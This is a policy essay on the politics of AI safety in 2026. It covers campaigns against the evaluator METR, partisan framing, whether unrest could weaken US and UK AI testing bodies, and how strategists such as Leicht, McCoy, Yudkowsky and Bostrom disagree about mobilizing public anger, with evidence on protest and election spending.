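Attacks on METR could do more damage than attacks on activists, because governments rely on a few outside evaluators to learn what happens inside AI companies. Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an evaluator would raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the evaluator raises the alarm, the official should increase that estimate to 47%.

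Now suppose a campaign convinces the official that there is an even chance the evaluator is a "doomer" who would raise the alarm about any model. The same warning would then raise the official's estimate only to about 15%. The evaluator's work hasn't changed, but a warning that might have stopped a release now probably won't.

An evaluator's best defense is a record of finding some models safe enough. METR has one, since it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. So far the campaign doesn't seem to have reduced METR's influence much. In November a British parliamentary committee took METR's report seriously enough to question Anthropic about the redactions. But the officials most likely to have changed their minds are in Washington, and no published poll measures whether trust in METR has fallen.

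### Safety as a partisan badge

If people come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, supporting it will hurt Republican politicians. This effect has the most evidence. The president has called the fear a hoax, Thayer presented the alarm as a Democratic operation, and most of the members of Congress who responded to Coxon were Democrats. YouGov's polls also show a gap between liberals and conservatives, but it had been widening since 2023, so the September campaign can't be its only cause.

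Some Republicans still support AI safety. Fortune reports that the first political response to Coxon was bipartisan, with both Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Sanders expressing concern. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes conservatives who came to the issue for their own reasons, such as Texas state senator Angela Paxton. She objected to the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws because it would have undone a law she had just helped pass to protect children. Her objection had nothing to do with effective altruism, so attacks on that movement are unlikely to change her mind.

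Safety groups have tried to keep their cause bipartisan, sometimes in ways that help their critics. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that, from the summer of 2025, leaders of the Center for AI Safety took part in talks about creating Humans First, a populist group that recruits conservatives. Conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley may listen to Humans First even if they would ignore a Berkeley researcher. But if they learn about the center's role from a hostile post on X, they may conclude that Thayer was right.

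## Whether unrest would weaken governments' ability to govern frontier AI

An official who distrusts outside evaluators can still ask the government's own experts. A severe enough backlash might remove that option too, because a government coping with riots, long strikes or mass protests has less time, money and authority for everything else. This concern applies to unrest, not to electoral backlash such as voters punishing a senator over a data center.

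### What a government needs

To govern frontier AI, a government needs staff who can tell whether a model is dangerous and developers who give them access to it. The government also needs to fund this work every year, because staff have to test each new model from scratch. An official needs the legal power to stop a project, and the public has to accept the use of that power even when it takes away a product people rely on.

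The testing is specialized work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. Timely access to models can be hard to get, even for a government. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos, the model that found old security flaws, weeks after the company announced it in April 2026.

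### The American and British testing bodies

The US body is CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is far smaller and much less stable than its British counterpart.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
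| Yearly funding | About $15 million | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Latest funding news | A House bill would authorize $20 million | An extra £120 million, announced in October |
| Leadership in 2026 | One director removed, one resigned, an acting head since July | An interim director, then two new directors |
| Published model assessments | Stopped in June | Continue, though much research stays private |
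| Legal power to block a model | None | None |

The British funding figure is inferred from two comparisons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which includes a temporary loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's regular $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. The staff count is less certain. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees in all, but the British institute, AISI, says it has more than 100 technical staff alone.

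CAISI's troubles in 2026 had little to do with the public. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, lasted three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information (cited in Reuters 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would mute the staff's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring more money. PYMNTS reports that members of Congress questioned a proposed $325 million cut to CAISI's parent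 agency and the loss of nearly 500 federal technology workers.

The British institute has had a calmer but still difficult year. The prime minister changed in July, and the institute gained new directors. In September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Funding also doesn't guarantee the institute access to models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

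So far, alarm about AI seems to have helped both bodies. In June a House committee advanced the bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million but withdrew it. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported the amendment, and its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, suggested going higher in *Opening statement of Chairman Brian Babin at full committee markup*. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Obernolte said it underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission," according to FedScoop. None of this has yet given CAISI more money. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it.

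### How unrest could reach the testers

Unrest would probably first distract leaders from AI. The Treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff were among those who argued over what the White House should do about the Mythos model. The same people would manage a national emergency, and a decision about a model could be delayed for weeks while they dealt with troops or curfews. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Andy Burnham to struggle to balance domestic priorities with foreign affairs even in calm conditions.

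Losing staff would take longer to repair. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who accept lower pay for the sake of the mission may leave if the work starts to seem pointless, or if ministers want them to help police protests. Replacing them is slow. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a former institute employee complains of rigid promotion rules and lengthy security clearance, which can keep out experts who haven't lived in Britain for long.

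Unrest could also give ministers who fear crowds a reason to buy AI surveillance and to treat its developers as allies. That would make them less willing to stop those developers and make a seizure of power easier.

Falling trust in government mainly threatens its power to stop AI projects. If many people think the government is illegitimate, they will see an order to shut down a model as censorship or favoritism, even if the testers who judged the model dangerous are right.

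No government would need to close an AI testing body to pay for police or unemployment relief. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The budget risk comes from across-the-board cuts, such as the automatic cuts in 2013 that took about 5% from most US domestic programs regardless of their purpose.

### When a temporary weakness becomes permanent

Governments can usually rebuild an agency after a crisis, but that may not be enough for AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier AI development halted.

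The paper assumes a system of restraint in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, limit research that lets developers do more with less compute, and verify that rival countries did the same. It describes 15 ways governments could lose this option, such as chips spreading too widely to track or a company releasing a model that can do AI research by itself. Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse and six as difficult to reverse.

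If unrest distracted a government during the months when a company trained a dangerous model, the government couldn't undo the result by paying attention later. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which a government can find, but running it takes only a few. Even if the developer deleted the model, other countries couldn't be sure that no copy survived.

Even without such a model, a limit on compute goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. By the slowest estimate Barnett cites, if a government did not update its limit during a two-year crisis, the limit would be nine times too high by the end.

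Unrest is not among the paper's five political dangers, which include dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies and conflict between countries. The paper mentions public anger only as something that could help. Barnett expects that people who enjoy or depend on AI may oppose restraint, and suggests that job losses or the misuse of AI might weaken their support for further development. This is plausible, but public acceptance is only one of the things a government needs. Under the paper's proposals, governments would also collect reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and perhaps place permanent inspectors inside companies. Without this information, a government would not know when to act, even if the public supported restraint.

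Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. We therefore can't say how long a government could safely be distracted, but distraction becomes more dangerous as models come closer to automating AI research.

### What followed the Swing riots

From the summer of 1830, farm laborers across southern and eastern England broke threshing machines, burned hay and demanded higher wages, often in the name of an invented leader, "Captain Swing." Threshing had been their main winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to trace where farmers had adopted the machines, and found more riots in those places. They checked whether the machines caused the riots by using each parish's share of heavy soil, which affected how useful the machines were. Parishes where laborers could find other work had less rioting.

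Parliamentary reform was the main issue in the next general election, in 1831. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that those with more riots elected more supporters of reform. Voters were mostly men of property, and the nearby riots probably convinced them that refusing change was dangerous. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

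This fits a theory that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2000. Suppose the poor can credibly threaten revolt in only one year out of ten. The rich could promise them a payment every year, but would be under pressure to pay only in that one, so the promise is worth about a tenth of its face value. Knowing this, the poor hold out for something the rich can't easily take back, such as the vote. If the poor could threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, ordinary payments would be enough. The theory therefore predicts that a short, frightening burst of unrest is more likely to produce lasting reform than a steady threat. For AI, the equivalent of the vote would be a law and a permanent agency, rather than a voluntary accord that companies can abandon once the public calms down.

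The historical evidence that violence works is weaker than this suggests. Aidt and Franck later studied how members of Parliament voted on the first reform bill in March 1831, when it survived by a single vote. They found that peaceful agitation and public support mattered, while violence had some influence in towns but none in the countryside. The laborers gained little. Courts had 19 hanged and sent roughly 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act left most laborers without a vote. A reform can ease the fears of the people who pass it without addressing the complaint that set off the unrest.

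### Evidence that unrest damages governments

Other research, however, links unrest to economic damage. Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti compared 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found that politically unstable ones invested less. Their measure of instability included coups, assassinations and deaths in mass violence, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of protests over data centers. A 2021 study by Metodij Hadzi-Vaskov, Samuel Pienknagura and Luca Antonio Ricci at the International Monetary Fund used news reports to identify major outbreaks of unrest and found that output was about 1% lower six quarters later. The drop was smaller in countries with strong institutions. Lower investment might also slow AI companies, but they can raise money in a slump more easily than a testing body can.

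Unrest can also stall a policy that experts support. In France, the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax began in November 2018, and within three weeks the government suspended the next increase in the tax. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people afterward about a carbon tax that would return all the revenue equally to every adult. Most rejected it and overestimated what they would lose, and opponents tended to dismiss evidence that they would gain. A government that wanted to switch off a widely used AI model during unrest could meet the same disbelief.

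Violence can also draw attention away from a movement's cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that nonviolent protest drew attention to civil rights, while violence by protesters moved news coverage and political speeches toward law and order. Using rainfall to isolate the effect of this violence, he estimated that it shifted 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, enough to decide that year's presidential election. Yet Congress passed the Fair Housing Act that April, within a week of Martin Luther King's assassination, amid riots in more than a hundred cities. The bill was already close to passing, which may be why unrest sped it up.

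### How much unrest it would take

A technical program can survive enormous protests if they are brief. In the summer of 2020, between 15 and 26 million Americans joined demonstrations after a police officer murdered George Floyd. In the same months the federal government was running Operation Warp Speed, its Covid vaccine program, which produced an authorized vaccine that December. But Warp Speed had a huge budget and the president's backing, and AI testing in the United States has neither.

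Unrest would probably have to continue for a year or two to do lasting damage to a well-funded AI agency like Britain's, long enough to affect more than one budget and exhaust the patience of its staff. It would also have to be nationwide and directed at the government, so that ministers lost office in quick succession or large numbers of people stopped obeying the law. This is a judgment from a handful of cases, since nobody has studied how AI agencies perform during unrest.

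Unrest over AI in 2026 came nowhere near weakening a government's ability to govern. Opponents of AI mostly voted, petitioned and attended meetings, and the violence amounted to a few attacks and threats, such as the firebomb at Sam Altman's home. The Swing riots involved far more disorder and still failed to bring down the state.

A much lower level of unrest could cripple CAISI, because it has so few people. If threats made half a dozen of its specialists resign, it might lose the ability to test AI models for biological weapons risks, while the same threats would barely affect a large ministry. But internal politics did more harm to CAISI in 2026 than any protester, and a hostile White House is still more likely than unrest to make it fail.

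Mass job losses are the most plausible cause of unrest large enough to weaken governments' ability to govern frontier AI, and evidence from the Swing riots suggests that they are most likely to cause it where people have no other work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes an October package that includes £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and how Britain should prepare.

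## Why AI safety strategists disagree about encouraging public hostility

If mass job losses come, people will be angry whatever safety advocates do. Advocates could keep away from that anger, recruit people who feel it, direct it at particular targets or warn against it. Strategists who agree that AI could kill everyone are split among these options, mainly because they make different guesses about politics.

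### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the fullest case against organizing the public. He published the essay two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and he feared that the book would help start a popular movement.

People join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and they judge its success by progress on the demand. Changing the demand looks like betrayal and can split the group. But the useful demands in AI safety keep changing, because they depend on facts such as how good Chinese models are and how developers divide compute between training models and running them. Leicht thinks that a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10²⁵ training operations, would by now be fighting for something unworkable. Road-safety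 campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could judge their success by the number of deaths, but nobody can count changes in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories, such as a company keeping its best model for internal use, could raise that risk.

Road safety is a less comforting example than Leicht suggests, though. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and by 1984 Congress had passed a law that pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21. Lightner left the group the next year and later complained that it had turned against drinking in general. The group drifted from its original aim even though it could measure its progress by counting deaths.

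A drifting movement is easy to capture, meaning that aims with more support replace the one it was founded for. Leicht expects this to happen to a safety movement because the arguments about loss of control and misuse are complicated and have never caught on as a political platform. To grow, the movement would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and they would soon outnumber the founders. Politicians could then please the movement with any popular law about AI, including one that does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

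Capture can also leave a movement pushing a demand that no longer serves its aims. Germany's Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s, and it kept demanding that reactors close after climate change became its main concern. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023 while still burning coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the air pollution from replacing nuclear power was killing about 1,100 people a year.

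Leicht also worries that visible organizing would discredit the support that AI safety already has. In Leicht's view, senators voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition to overriding those laws was genuine. A few thousand activists matter to a senator mainly as evidence that many more people feel the same way. Activists recruited by donors are poor evidence of that, and opponents can point to the donors to dismiss everyone else who wants regulation.

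The Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, is evidence that protests can work despite outside money. National groups with wealthy donors helped organize its rallies, and Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, dismissed it as "Astroturf." The economists Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott compared places where it rained on the main day of rallies with places where it didn't. The dry places had bigger crowds, Republicans won more votes there in 2010, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively afterward.

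The main objection to Leicht is that a mass movement formed anyway, so safety advocates can no longer prevent one by refusing to build it. By the end of 2026, hundreds of local groups were fighting data centers, and almost none of them existed because of safety advocates.

### A coalition of people with closer complaints

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that safety advocates who stay out of mass politics will lose their say in AI law. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the law. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so they need allies who can deliver votes, strikes or boycotts. McCoy would start with the people AI has hurt most, because they will fight hardest.

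John Sherman of the AI Risk Network also wants parents and people who live near data centers as allies, and says he would "run full speed ahead" toward them. He aims to make unsafe AI "bad for business." Akshyae Singh runs an eight-week program that trains online video creators to explain AI risk to their audiences. Campaigners have plenty of public anger to draw on. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

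The main objection is that some partners' demands are much easier to satisfy than others. Suppose a legislator needs the backing of people worried about electricity bills, people worried about children and people worried about extinction. A rate cap and an age limit would satisfy most of the first two groups without burdening AI developers much. Once the law passed, the people worried about extinction would lose their allies. McCoy's side can reply that extinction already comes last when pollsters ask people to rank their fears of AI, so people worried about it have little to lose by joining the coalition.

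The defeat of federal preemption in 2025 is the best example of such a coalition winning, but its members only had to agree to oppose preemption. To pass a law on frontier models, they would have to agree on its contents and stay committed after winning the provisions they each wanted. Safety advocates were also a small part of that coalition. By Leicht's account, PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with the campaign led by Steve Bannon.

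The larger partners have their own aims. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026), a technology journalist who writes for opponents of the industry, describes voters as angry and united after November and wants the results to be only the beginning. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Merchant had similarly written that the public saw AI executives as powerful people whom democracy barely constrains. Someone with that view could be content with a company under better owners, even if it kept building the same models.

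### Putting extinction first

Yudkowsky, Soares and groups such as PauseAI want to tell people that AI could kill everyone and ask for a halt to its development. This is a recent change for Yudkowsky and Soares, who had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. Soares toured to promote their book and spoke at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco.

They argue that few voters would accept an international halt unless they believed the alternative was death, because a halt would cost investors enormous sums and require governments to let others inspect their data centers. A campaign that recruits people over AI's water use will lose them when a company starts recycling its water. The demand to stop is also simple and doesn't change with each new training method, which answers part of Leicht's argument. But it loses some credibility whenever a model that campaigners wanted to prevent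 comes out and nothing terrible happens, even if the danger is growing.

The main objection is that few people act on this fear, even among voters who expect extinction. These advocates' greatest political success also came through Senator Bernie Sanders, who has a different following. He proposed the data-center moratorium a month after meeting Yudkowsky and Soares. By September he was asking for an immediate pause, but Puel (2026), in *Bernie Sanders : « Nous devons mettre l’IA en pause. IMMÉDIATEMENT »*, quotes him as saying that humanity's future can't be left to a handful of tech oligarchs, which is what his supporters had heard him say about health insurance and banks for decades.

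### Using anger selectively

Some strategists would use public anger only to support a particular law. Leicht favors narrow groups over a movement, with each group speaking for people who have a real stake, such as workers, artists or the young. His model is Encode, which began as a youth organization and made progress on laws against sexual images of children. A narrow group is less likely to drift from its purpose. If it embarrasses itself, it does less damage to safety researchers because few people think of it as a safety group.

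Encode also sponsored California's SB 53, a frontier AI law. Encode is the best evidence for the selective approach, because it built a reputation on a popular cause and then helped to pass a law about catastrophe. But narrow groups still face suspicion. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about the group's funding and any connection to him. Encode denied taking his money. Narrow groups may also be too small to win laws that the industry fears, and none was strong enough to keep the outside audits in SB 53.

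### Bostrom's fear of a permanent pause

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of losing control of AI, but he now treats a backlash as a danger in itself. In a 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd, he welcomed the new attention to AI's risks but said he had begun to worry that it might go too far. He feared that AI could become so stigmatized that nobody dared to defend it, and that governments might ban advanced AI permanently. He thought a permanent ban would be a tragedy, because he believes every very good future for humanity depends on superintelligence.

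Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes Bostrom's February paper on timing as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration." The paper recommends only a brief pause, and only once developers have very capable systems, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. About 60 million people die every year, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

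The argument depends on counting only people alive today. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which also counted future generations, Bostrom himself calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who gives future people substantial weight will fear an indefinite pause much less than a catastrophe, provided later generations could end the pause.

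Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force more than 45 years later. Other pauses ended within a few years. Biologists stopped some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them within about two years, after agreeing on safety rules. In 2014 the American government stopped funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017. The biologists could end their pause by writing the rules, while California's ban depends on a federal decision that nobody has an urgent reason to make.

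### The Sanders moratorium

The Sanders moratorium divides these strategists clearly. Few of them have published a verdict on it, but their arguments imply one.

| Position | What it implies about the moratorium |
|---|---|
| No mass movement (Leicht) | Oppose it, because demands that draw crowds often make poor policy |
| Broad coalition (McCoy, Sherman) | Support it, because data centers are where many people feel the power of AI companies |
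| Extinction first (Yudkowsky, Soares, PauseAI) | Accept it only as a step toward an international halt |
| Selective use (Encode) | Put the effort into testing, liability and child safety instead |
| Fear of a permanent pause (Bostrom) | Oppose it, because it comes too early and has no fixed end |

Some people who share Sanders's fear of superintelligence also opposed the bill when he announced it. They doubted that a temporary halt would slow frontier AI by more than a few months, but they worried more about the bill's effect on later laws. They feared that people who came to know AI safety through the bill would judge it by the bill's left-wing sponsors and by the environmental complaints behind much of the opposition to data centers. Republicans could then easily dismiss a better-designed proposal, such as international monitoring of compute, as another version of the moratorium. David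 Sacks and other technology investors had already turned against the left by 2024, partly because they thought its technology policy had gone too far, and they later shaped Trump's AI policy.

Some environmental complaints about AI are stronger than others. Cooling American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is roughly a thirtieth of what the country's golf courses use, by the golf industry's figures, although a single large site can strain a small town's supply. The complaint about electricity is stronger. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed more than $9 billion of the cost of reserving power for 2025–26 to data centers. A safety advocate who repeats the claim about national water use will lose credibility with officials who check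 it. The electricity claim is accurate, but it is not a reason to worry about extinction.

Democratic campaign advertising gives some support to the fear that AI safety will become one party's cause. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democratic campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big companies and wants Democrats to keep running these advertisements, so it had a reason to count generously. The content of the advertisements matters more than the total. Most tied the industry to the cost of living or to corruption, and several attacked Republicans through Trump's billionaire donors, so a Republican senator who dislikes data centers can't easily join the campaign.

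Opposition to data centers is much less partisan among voters, and the gap between liberals and conservatives on human extinction began widening well before the bill.

Even critics of the moratorium bill thought it could help in one way, by making a pause a normal subject in Washington and then failing. Something like that may have happened, since the bill didn't pass and Sanders moved on to a ban on superintelligence within six months. If the bill lost votes for later laws, that will only become clear when one of those laws needs them.

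### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Leicht warns that any excess by protesters will hurt the researchers and policy groups that officials take seriously. Social scientists call the effect of radicals on a movement's moderates a radical flank effect, and it can help the moderates or hurt them.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one, in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement and a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose because it looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical goals without radical tactics did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, PauseAI's demand for a worldwide halt won't make a group that evaluates AI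 models look more reasonable, but Stop AI's blockades might.

A British study found a similar effect outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, support for climate policies did not change, and policy support matters more to AI safety advocates than the popularity of their organizations.

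Disruptive protest usually hurts the groups that do it. In six experiments with about 3,400 people, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that blocking roads or damaging property made observers identify less with the protesters and support their cause less.

Evidence is mixed on whether violence helps a movement. In 2016 a riot broke out in Barcelona during a survey, and Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for the protest movement linked to the riot was 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed afterward. In Los Angeles, however, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the 1992 riot was followed by more votes for spending on public schools, especially near the violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied 106 large nonviolent campaigns against governments and found that having an armed group alongside them made no difference to success on average,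 but it did reduce participation, and campaigns with fewer participants were usually less likely to win.

These studies mostly concern movements that the public already knew well. Few people could name one AI safety group, so a protest may be the first thing they learn about the field. Radicals help moderates only if observers can tell the two apart. In Washington, critics already treat evaluators, protesters and donors as one network, and the groups do share some funders. Disruption is therefore more likely to help moderate safety groups with the public than with officials. Violence is wrong, and it is also unlikely to win over either group.

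### What three political networks bought in 2026

Three networks each tested a different approach in the November elections. They spent through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The safety network Public First is separate from the polling firm of the same name.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
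| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support in both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
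| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Gage puts the industry's side at $27.9 million and the other two networks together at $44.4 million. Stan cites another tracker that gives a higher total of $79 million. The side that wanted regulation outspent the industry by either count, which weakens McCoy's claim that safety advocates can never match the industry's money. But much of the pro-regulation money came from one AI company, Anthropic, which could stop giving.

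The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, but he told the two AI companies he held responsible that he wouldn't take cues from either of them, according to Fortune (2026). Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result a tactical defeat and a strategic victory. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that few politicians still feared the industry's network after the race. Both men have an interest in saying so, but the network had meant to deter legislators from writing laws like Bores's, and it did change its approach. Days before the general election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the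 Midterms* that the industry's committees were shifting tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The Democratic wave also makes these results hard to interpret. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First backed in notable races that November. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. In one Florida district the networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry-backed Democrat beat the Republican backed by the safety network. A candidate's position on AI predicted very little, while party predicted the result for 12 of the 13 candidates.

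The populist groups' perfect record needs the same caution. Gage counts 11 wins in 11 attempts, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they beat ten different people. Nine of those were Republicans, mostly in close races. If each had an independent 80% chance of losing anyway, all nine would have lost about 13% of the time. The real chance would be higher because a national swing affects every race. Political groups also tend to choose races they expect to win. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

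The tenth loser was a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, so a swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported in October that the group had said it would go after candidates of both parties. Gomez's defeat is the best evidence that the populists' money mattered, but it is a single race, and he had won by less than three points in 2022.

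Even if the populists deserve full credit for their victories, those victories may not help with catastrophic risk. Gage says the populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Candidates who benefited from their spending have no obligation to people who fear losing control of AI. Public First did try to create such an obligation among Republicans, but most of the Republicans it backed will not be in Congress.

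### The questions on which the positions turn

How much time remains before AI becomes dangerous matters most. A campaign for a nuclear freeze began in 1980 and drew about a million people to a march in New York in 1982, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If AI systems take over most AI research before then, a law that has to wait for the next president will come too late. Strategists should then favor whatever moves companies, states and the current administration, including the anger that already exists, even if using it makes later cooperation somewhat harder. If the dangerous period is ten years away, there is time for capture and partisan labels to do serious harm, and Leicht's patience looks wiser.

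Leicht's strategy also requires officials to listen to experts. In 2026, officials listened when experts had something concrete to show them. But when models emerged that could find security flaws, Washington reacted quickly with improvised controls and passed no lasting federal law. California did pass a law, but experts there were dealing with a legislature that wanted one. Public pressure therefore seems more useful for passing a federal law, and expertise for deciding what it should require.

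Bostrom fears that a pause could become permanent, and that risk depends on how the pause would end. A pause that developers can end by meeting a published safety standard is less likely to become permanent than one that lasts until Congress acts, like the one in the Sanders bill. Strategists on both sides could accept a safety standard as the condition for ending a pause, although it would be useless to anyone who thinks no standard can make superintelligence safe.

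Nobody knows whether advocates can steer public anger once they have raised it. The German Greens kept closing reactors after their main concern had changed, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving drifted from its founder's aim. In both cases, members pushed for more of what had first worked. Encode's move from child safety to frontier AI is a more hopeful example, but a crowd can't change direction the way a small staff can. It would help to know whether people who fought a data center later support limits on frontier models or stop campaigning once the developer leaves. Pollsters could start by asking in the dozens of towns that have already won such fights.
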